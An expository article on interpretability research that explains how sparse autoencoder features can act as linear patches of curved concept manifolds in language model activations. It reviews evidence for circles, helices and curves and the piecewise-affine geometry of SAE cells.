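# Sparse autoencoder features as linear patches of a data manifold

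## What are a sparse autoencoder, a concept dictionary and a data manifold?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that a person can then say what each direction represents. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have used SAEs heavily since 2023, but how to interpret a single dictionary entry is less clear than it first seemed.

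For any concept that comes in degrees, such as temperature, it can be unclear whether an SAE has found separate concepts or pieces of one. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one dictionary entry labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another labeled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". For the paper behind that article, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also gave the model 150 prompts of the form "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers. Similar temperatures produced nearby internal states, and together the states formed one smooth structure. The cold entry fires at one end of this structure and the heat entry at the other.

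### Activations, superposition and linear representation

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input position. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words). At layer 19, Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

Reading the numbers one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks but warned that it was unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

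Superposition causes interference between concepts. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than $m$ concepts some directions must overlap, and a readout along one direction picks up part of another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two concepts in one dimension. Suppose the network stores the single number $h = a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two concepts and neither is ever negative. If both concepts are rare, a positive $h$ nearly always means that only $a$ is present, and a negative $h$ that only $b$ is. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero then recovers $a$ from $h$ and $b$ from $-h$, and makes errors only when both concepts are present. As the concepts get rarer, the share of variance that this decoder misses goes to zero,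 whereas every linear decoder misses at least half. Recovery therefore depends on sparsity and a nonlinear step, and an SAE has both.

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept is one direction in activation space and that concepts combine by addition. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $h$ is the activation and $c_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th concept. The standard example comes from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

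*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts networks use are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and the survey lists several, including circles for days of the week and spirals for numbers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. The survey also points out that whether a concept appears linear depends on how the researcher words it. In a model of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations) could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A representation that looks nonlinear may therefore be linear when the concept is described differently.

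### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of concept directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does this in three steps, given here in the notation of *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025). Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers, and let $d$ be the size of the dictionary, usually several times $n$.

1. The encoder computes one score for each dictionary entry: $v = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$.
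2. An activation function $\rho$ sets most of the scores to zero. The result, $z = \rho(v)$, is the code.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation: $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$.

The columns $d_1, \dots, d_d$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, so the last step amounts to

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i ,$$

a fixed offset plus each atom times its strength. An atom together with the encoder's rule for when and how strongly it fires is a feature. The list of atoms becomes a concept dictionary once somebody attaches a meaning to each entry. The SAE supplies only the vectors.

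Three choices of $\rho$ are common. ReLU keeps a score if it is positive and otherwise sets it to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores, whatever their size, and sets the rest to zero.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over a large number of activations. For a ReLU SAE the usual loss is

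$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second penalises the total strength in the code (the $\ell_1$ penalty), and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. JumpReLU SAEs can penalise the number of nonzero entries instead. TopK needs no penalty, since the code is sparse by construction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, fix every atom at the same length, because otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by making the atoms longer and the strengths smaller.

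A toy example with two-dimensional activations and three atoms makes the arithmetic concrete. Let the atoms be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, and let the encoder score each atom by its dot product with the activation, with all offsets at zero. For $x = (3, 1)$ the scores are 3, 1 and −2.6. ReLU turns them into the code $(3, 1, 0)$, and the decoder returns

$$3 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0, 1) = (3, 1),$$

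an exact reconstruction from two of the three atoms. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0 + 0.1 \cdot 4 = 0.4$. Oddly, this is not the best available code. Lower both strengths by 0.05 and the error rises to 0.005 while the penalty falls to 0.39, for a total of 0.395, so the $\ell_1$ penalty pushes strengths slightly below their accurate values. A JumpReLU SAE with $\tau = 0.5$ would keep both strengths as they are. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ would keep only the first atom, return $(3, 0)$ and accept a squared error of 1.

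Real dictionaries are much larger. Bhalla and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 atoms for the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64, 128 or 256 atoms active per token. They analysed only SAEs that accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the activations. SAEs are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from few atoms, so researchers have to check afterwards whether those atoms also match concepts.

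### Manifolds in activation space

A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as a curve looks like a straight line and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. A concept manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which the value of one concept varies. Calling these sets manifolds goes a little beyond what anyone has shown. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and use it for the curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie.

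Such a shape has an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and an embedding dimension, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle locates a point on it, and embedding dimension two, because it fits in a plane but not in a line. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, also has intrinsic dimension one, because the distance along the coil locates a point. Its embedding dimension is three, because it climbs as it turns and so doesn't fit in a plane.

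| Shape | Position of a point | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | $(r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | $(r\cos\theta,\; r\sin\theta,\; \alpha\theta)$ | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere | two angles | 2 | 3 |
| Flat disk | one angle and a radius | 2 | 2 |

A shape is curved if its two dimensions differ. The flat disk, whose two dimensions are equal, is included for contrast. In a language model, the flat space that contains the shape is a low-dimensional slice of a much larger space, tilted at some angle to the coordinate axes. For example, a circle in Llama's activation space lies in a two-dimensional plane within a 4,096-dimensional space.

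Bhalla and colleagues list days of the week as a circle, years as a helix and temperature as a "line". Here "line" presumably means that the temperature values run in order from one end to the other without closing into a loop. A line in this sense can bend, so we can't infer from the label how much the temperature curve bends.

Here the data points in "data manifold" are activations, whereas elsewhere in machine learning the phrase often refers to a set of images or texts. For the sentence about the weather, an SAE receives only the 4,096 numbers that the model computes at one layer for the last token. The same sentence gives different numbers at another layer or in another model, so any statement about "the temperature manifold" is short for a statement about one model, one layer and one set of prompts.

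Manifolds also fit into the additive picture from earlier. An activation usually carries several concepts at once, and Bhalla and colleagues model it as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i , \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i ,$$

where $S$ is the small set of active concepts and $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold of concept $i$ in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the model as a setting in which they can prove things, and do not claim that real networks obey it.

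### Two readings of an atom

On the whole-concept reading, an atom stands for one concept, and its strength indicates how intensely or how surely the concept is present. This was the hope in the SAE papers of 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They supposed that more complex directions are built from a basic set of meaningful ones, which they called "features." Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown true vectors, and wanted a dictionary with a close match for each. Their ideal feature would fire only on text that corresponds to a single real-world feature. *Position* (2025), which argues for SAEs as tools of discovery, still defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence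 of a single concept.

The whole-concept reading was a working assumption, and the 2023 papers already reported some cases that fit it poorly. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fired on apostrophes but not on all of them, and two more that fired on apostrophes in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't". Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some idealised set of features, but took no position on whether models are really composed of features. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), early work on dictionary learning had also speculated about multi-dimensional feature manifolds.

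On the local-piece reading, a concept may be a whole manifold, and one atom represents only the part on which its feature fires, called the feature's receptive field. One reason to expect this is geometric. Strengths in the code are never negative, so one atom on its own can only produce points along a straight ray, which meets a circle in at most two places. Reconstructing the whole circle therefore takes several atoms. Four are enough if they point right, up, left and down from the centre and a ReLU encoder scores each atom by its dot product with the input. The reconstruction is then exact, but each atom fires on only half of the circle, so no single atom represents the whole concept.

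Under this reading, the label "Cold weather and its effects" can be accurate but misleading, because it makes part of a scale sound like a separate concept. The size of a dictionary is also weak evidence of how many concepts the model has.

The two readings give different accounts of a prompt about a mild day, say 60 degrees, if neither the cold feature nor the heat feature fires. On the whole-concept reading, the zeros mean that two concepts are absent and imply nothing more about temperature. On the local-piece reading, 60 degrees is a point between cold and heat on the same curve, so some other feature should fire there, and the zeros for cold and heat help locate the temperature on the curve.

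## Do neural networks place concepts on curved surfaces?

The view that sparse autoencoder features are linear patches of a manifold assumes that models place some concepts on curves or curved surfaces. If a model stored temperature along a straight line, a single feature could in principle cover the whole scale, without dividing it into patches. For days of the week, months and character counts, researchers have moved an activation to another position on a curve and seen the model's output change to match. The evidence for other concepts is weaker, and some of it would look the same even if the model didn't use the curve.

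Most of this work relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Plotting the points along the first two or three of these directions, called principal components, gives a picture of a cloud that occupies thousands of dimensions.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Two unrelated one-dimensional concepts plotted against each other also fill a plane, so the researchers first had to define when a multi-dimensional representation is more than a combination of lower-dimensional ones. They call such a representation an irreducible multi-dimensional feature, where "feature" means any function that assigns a vector to an input, not an SAE feature.

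A representation is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- **Separable:** the two groups are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- **Mixture:** $b$ is zero on a fixed share of the inputs, and the rest of the distribution does not overlap with that share. Dog breeds would fit this if each breed had its own axis.

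A circle satisfies neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical coordinate must be 0, and if the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical coordinate must be 1 or −1. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, and no choice of axes removes the dependence because a circle looks the same after any rotation. A straight line also intersects a circle in at most two points, so no sizeable share of the circle can lie at $b = 0$.

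Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely they fit. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information (how much one coordinate reveals about the other) over all rotations. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around one straight line. A representation is a good candidate if its separability index is high and its mixture index is low. They grouped the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, into 1,000 clusters and scored what each cluster reconstructed. The clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. They had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is as much a test of the score as of the circles. Under another way of combining the two indices, the months fell to 105th.

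A model could contain these circles without using them, so three models were tested on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, about as many as it would have by always naming the same day.

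For the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the first five principal components to a unit circle, with the days at equal angles. They then took a prompt about one day, such as Monday, and overwrote its circle coordinates with those of another day. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so that only the position on the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this moved the model's next-word scores almost as far towards the new answer as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

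The probe can come close to making a circle where none exists, because it has five components to combine. Seven points that are equally far apart have no circular order, yet a suitable linear projection from the six dimensions they occupy arranges them as a regular heptagon. Engels and colleagues largely addressed this weakness by fitting a second probe inside the two-dimensional plane that their SAE clusters had picked out, where a linear probe can only rotate, stretch or shear the existing arrangement. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening with this second probe had a somewhat weaker effect (an average change of −2.01 in the score difference, against −2.58 for the ordinary probe). When applied at layer 6, the second probe still gave −2.32, whereas the ordinary layer-8 probe had almost no effect.

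The plots also show the seven days at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, and many different curves could pass through those seven points. Engels and colleagues therefore plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. But they made this plot at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, and interventions on the day token stop working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. So positions between the days exist, but it is unclear whether the model uses them.

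In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took GPT-2's representations of the years 1900 to 1999, linked each one to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured each year's distance from 1900 along these links. Ordering the years by this distance matched calendar order almost exactly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

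### A curve for counting characters

The most detailed case comes from Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. Its input is a list of tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. The prompts were ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

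After layer 1, a linear probe recovers the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the count doesn't lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. It took six components to account for 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages traced a twisting curve that looked like a helix. A linear probe can still recover the count from such a curve because the height of a helix rises steadily as you move along it.

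The model computes with this curve by rotating it. It has a second curve for line width, stored at the line breaks. A count and the same width are only loosely aligned in activation space, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) rotate the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Such a head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full. A single head's output is ambiguous (one head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining), so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

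The network's late layers represent the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from those that do not. On real text, this boundary separated tokens before a line break from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

The model could not have compared the count with the width this way if it had represented them along a straight line. Linear operations can only scale and shift a single number, and the product of the count and the width keeps growing instead of peaking where the two nearly match. Fitting 150 counts on a line would also require either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts.

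Two interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that contains the curve, the model's predictions got substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on its last line, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. The model's choice between continuing and breaking the line changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part.

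Ten features lie along the curve. They come from the 10-million-feature dictionary of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Each feature fires over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. For most counts, two features are active. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the result followed the original curve closely, with mild kinks near the feature vectors.

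### Nine concepts in one layer of Llama

Days and character counts could be special cases, since both involve arithmetic. Bhalla and colleagues looked at a wider range of concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. For most concepts, they wrote a sentence template and varied one value in it. For the rest, they collected texts that differ in the concept being studied. They took the layer-19 activation at the last token of each text and applied PCA to each concept's activations.

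| Concept | Texts | Template or source | Shape they assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | about 900 | "The hex code … is for the color" | paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Temperature | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | line |
| Age | 99 | "They are … years old." | line |
| Geography | about 4,000 | coordinates, then "are in the country of" | hierarchical tree |
| Days | 420 | a time of day and a weekday | circle |
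| Years | 199 | "The date is …" | helix |
| Formality | 1,000 | an existing dataset on formality | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | WikiText | line |
| Political bias | varies | GPT-5 variations on an existing dataset | one-dimensional |

Colours form a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as a second coordinate. Most of the other concepts form curves. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length are labelled "line", so the nine concepts together are weaker evidence for curvature than their number suggests. The temperature prompts all end in the token "outside", so any differences between the activations there must come from context that the model has carried forward from the number earlier in the prompt.

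Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether position on these shapes affects the output, for five of the concepts. For temperature the procedure was as follows:

1. Keep enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance.
2. Sort the prompts into 5 to 10 equal temperature ranges and average the activations in each.
3. Mark 5 to 10 evenly spaced points on the straight segment between each pair of neighbouring averages.
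4. Take a prompt from the middle of the scale, and add to its layer-19 activation the difference between one of these points and the overall mean.
5. Continue the prompt with ", which is" and record the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning".

As the added vector moved along the path, the probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected direction. The smoothness is unsurprising, because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so small enough steps always produce small changes. It is more informative that the probabilities of the right words rose and fell in the right order. This shows that the differences between the averages affect what the model predicts, but it doesn't establish that curvature matters. A single straight path from the coldest average to the hottest might produce the same sequence of words, and the procedure doesn't include that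 comparison.

### Why similarity produces curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to how often words occur together. They start from word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from co-occurrence counts. In these models the dot product of the vectors for words $i$ and $j$ approximates

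$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. The key assumption is that for words on a common scale, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between them. January and March would then be as closely associated as June and August.

An example with the four seasons shows how a table of associations alone can produce a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. PCA first removes the average, which here means subtracting 0.5 from every entry. This leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are the dot products of four points at $(0.71, 0)$, $(0, 0.71)$, $(-0.71, 0)$ and $(0, -0.71)$. These points place the seasons in order around a circle.

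For more words the same calculation gives a series of waves. Let $x$ run from −1 to 1 over the year. Up to a constant factor, the principal components of the word at position $x$ are

$$\big[\,a_1 \cos \pi x,\; a_1 \sin \pi x,\; a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\; a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\big].$$

The first pair traces the circle, and the later pairs add ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that associations between months fade roughly exponentially with distance. In the limit of many words, this gives $a_n = \sqrt{2\sigma / (1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2)}$, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the associations fade. So $a_2$ is always more than half of $a_1$, and the loop is never close to a flat circle. This fits what Modell and colleagues saw when they replotted the day and month circles from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, where the loops rise and fall along the third component. For scales with two ends, such as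 years, the first wave rises from one end to the other, and the later waves add bends and ripples to the curve.

The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, the months kept their arrangement at moderate embedding dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use also follows the time of year. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the support for large language models is the match between prediction and measurement.

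### How much a curved plot proves

The same mathematics produces a curve from fading similarity alone. If the vectors for "cold", "mild" and "hot" have length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0 between the extremes, then cold and hot are each at distance 1 from mild. The distance from cold to hot is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, whereas on a straight line it would be 2, so the three points form a right angle at "mild". Gurnee and colleagues similarly produced ripples without a language model. They took 150 vectors around an idealised circle, each similar only to its near neighbours, and projected them to five dimensions.

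The bend that PCA shows in the three-temperature example is really present in the vectors, but the model may or may not use it. Engels and colleagues mention a U-shaped curve that others had found for the numbers 0 to 100 in GPT-2, which turned out to have no causal role. The interventions on days, months and character counts are therefore much stronger evidence than the plots.

Another worry is that the shapes might come from the prompt templates and be hard to find in ordinary text. If a set of prompts differs in only one value, the largest principal components will mostly reflect that value, so an orderly plot is close to guaranteed. This worry has a good answer for months and years, since the shapes also appear in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which use no prompts. It still partly applies to temperature and age, which Bhalla and colleagues studied through one template each.

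Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) formally tested the manifold hypothesis in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, though on different vectors. They examined input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the first layer. On a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold, the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of a point grows like $r^d$, so a plot of log count against $\log r$ has a constant slope of $d$. They rejected the hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as $r$ grows but never to rise. The slope would fall for a rope, for example, which is three-dimensional up close but looks like a line from afar.

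| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting the looser hypothesis (small / large distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejected only about 0.1% of the tokens in each vocabulary, but one genuine exception is enough to rule out a single smooth, gently curved manifold. The other tokens are not evidence for such a manifold, because the test can only reject one. It also cannot distinguish a sharp corner from very strong curvature.

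This result is only weak evidence against concept manifolds. The test treats all tokens as one set, but the concept manifold hypothesis is about the activations for one concept at one layer. If activations are sums of points from several manifolds, as in the model that Bhalla and colleagues use, the set of all activations should not have a constant dimension, because different inputs involve different concepts. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) also interprets the finding as a critique of global manifolds, and cites later work that describes the space as separate smooth pieces.

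A measurement of local flatness is equally inconclusive. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neighbourhoods of hidden states in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters are almost flat, with only about one part in 100,000 of the local variance lying outside the main subspace. The paper treats this as support for a smooth manifold. A smooth manifold must be locally flat, but a perfectly flat set would also pass this test.

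Nobody knows how common such shapes are. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous, but they chose concepts that vary continuously, which are the most likely to form curves. Engels and colleagues searched without choosing concepts in advance and recognised few interpretable cases among their 1,000 clusters. They could not tell whether their method missed others, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether few exist.

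## In what exact sense is a sparse autoencoder made of linear patches?

An SAE reconstructs activations from flat pieces whether or not the activations lie on a curved surface. This follows from the SAE's formula, so it holds for every ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAE, even one trained on random noise, and it is not evidence that the data contain manifolds. Under this formula, a flat piece, or linear patch, can mean either the region where a particular set of features is active or the region where one particular feature is active.

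### One affine map for each set of active features

The only nonlinear step in an SAE is the choice of which scores to keep, because ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all leave the surviving scores unchanged. Let $S$ be the set of features that are active on an activation $x$, and let $P_S$ be the matrix that keeps the entries in $S$ and replaces the others with zero. The code is then $z = P_S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$, and putting this into the decoder gives

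$$\hat{x} = J_S\, x + c_S, \qquad J_S = W_{\text{dec}} P_S W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad c_S = W_{\text{dec}} P_S b_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

As long as $S$ stays the same, $J_S$ and $c_S$ are constant, so the map is affine, meaning it multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ (the encoder vector of feature $i$), then $J_S = \sum_{i \in S} d_i w_i^\top$. Each term can move the output only along $d_i$, so the rank of $J_S$, the number of independent directions in which the output can move, is at most $|S|$.

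The activations that share a set $S$ of active features form a cell. In a JumpReLU SAE, $x$ is in the cell of $S$ if $w_i \cdot x + b_i > \tau$ for every feature in $S$ and $w_j \cdot x + b_j < \tau$ for every other feature. ReLU is the case $\tau = 0$. In a TopK SAE, every score in $S$ must be larger than every score outside it. Each condition puts $x$ on one side of a flat boundary, so a cell is an intersection of half-spaces. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The reconstruction can jump at the boundaries in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, but it is continuous in a ReLU SAE because a feature's strength falls to zero at the boundary where it switches off.

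The earlier three-atom ReLU SAE, with atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$, has six cells, all wedges that meet at the origin. Where both coordinates are positive, the first two features are active and the affine map returns the input unchanged. Just below the right half of the horizontal axis, only the first feature is active, and the map sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0)$, so $(3,-1)$ becomes $(3,0)$. Being piecewise affine therefore does not guarantee that the SAE reconstructs inputs accurately in every cell.

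These pieces differ in two ways from the short tangent segments usually used to approximate a curve. First, the reconstruction is always $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus non-negative multiples of the active atoms, so the flat piece for every cell is a cone with its tip at $b_{\text{dec}}$. If only one feature is active, the piece is a ray, and for a circle centred on $b_{\text{dec}}$ that ray crosses the circle at a right angle instead of running along it. Second, the map within a cell is affine in the activation $x$, not in the value of the concept. As the temperature in a prompt changes, $x$ moves along a curve, and inside one cell $\hat{x}$ follows an affine image of that curve. The space that the active atoms span is flat, but with two or more active features the image can be just as curved as the original.

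Before the current interest in SAEs, *Deep Autoencoders* (Cosentino, Balestriero and Aazhang, 2020) described ordinary autoencoders as continuous piecewise affine approximations of a data manifold. An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow layer of $h$ units, which limits the rank of its affine map to at most $h$ in every cell. An SAE's middle layer is very wide, so only sparsity limits the rank, and in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs that limit varies from cell to cell. The decoders in *Deep Autoencoders* can also be nonlinear, whereas an SAE's decoder is a single affine map, so its encoder alone determines the cells.

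### The cells of a TopK SAE

Budd and colleagues worked out exactly which arrangements of cells TopK can produce. A Voronoi diagram divides space among centres, and each centre's cell contains the points closer to it than to any other centre. A power diagram does the same with an adjusted distance, $\|x - \mu_i\|^2 - \alpha_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the centre and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Raising a centre's weight enlarges its cell. A $K$-th order power diagram has one cell for each set of $K$ centres, containing the points for which all $K$ are closer, by the adjusted distance, than any other centre.

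The cells of a TopK SAE form such a diagram. To see why, use the encoder vectors as centres, $\mu_i = w_i$, and set the weights to $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|w_i\|^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|x - w_i\|^2 - \alpha_i = \|x\|^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every feature, so a higher score means a smaller adjusted distance, and keeping the $K$ highest scores is the same as keeping the $K$ nearest centres by that distance. The argument also works in reverse, so for every $K$-th order power diagram there is an encoder that produces it.

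Budd and colleagues also show that these cells form an ordinary power diagram, with one centre per set: the average of the $K$ encoder vectors in the set. The reverse fails, because a TopK SAE cannot produce every power diagram with the right number of cells. With four features and $K = 2$ there are six averages. In the plane, six freely chosen centres have twelve coordinates, whereas four encoder vectors have only eight, so most arrangements are out of reach. (The counterexample in the paper, the corners of a regular hexagon, doesn't work. Those corners are the pairwise averages of the three corners of an equilateral triangle and its centre.)

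The centres are encoder vectors, not atoms, so the encoder determines where each flat piece applies, while the decoder determines the piece itself. Budd and colleagues based a training method on this, which alternates between updating the encoder by gradient descent and solving for the best decoder. With the encoder fixed, finding the best decoder is an ordinary least-squares problem. The method did better than standard training when data were scarce, both on handwritten digits and on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

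### Cells and receptive fields

People label an SAE's dictionary one feature at a time, so the labels describe the second kind of patch. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature's receptive field over the whole activation space, not just on a manifold, and shows that this field is the union of all cells whose set $S$ includes the feature.

The shape of the union depends on the activation function. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires whenever its own score is high enough, regardless of the other features' scores, so its receptive field is a half-space. A TopK feature fires only if its score is also among the k highest, so the union of convex cells that forms its receptive field need not be convex.

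A feature's receptive field can be called a "linear patch" because the feature's strength is the same affine function, $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, in every cell of the field. Its contribution to the reconstruction, $z_i d_i$, is therefore also a single affine function of $x$ across the field. The full reconstruction, however, becomes a different affine function whenever another feature switches on or off.

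| | Cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | a set of active features | one feature |
| Shape in activation space | convex | half-space (ReLU, JumpReLU) or union of convex cells (TopK) |
| Affine throughout | the whole reconstruction | one feature's contribution |
| Overlap with others of its kind | none | common |
| Number in a TopK SAE | at most $\binom{d}{K}$ | $d$ |

There are $\binom{d}{K}$ ways to choose $K$ active features out of $d$. One of the TopK SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B has 32,768 features with 64 active, which allows about $10^{200}$ cells. They trained on 500 million tokens, so the training data can have landed in at most 500 million of them. Almost all the cells have never contained an activation, and nobody could label even the ones that have by hand.

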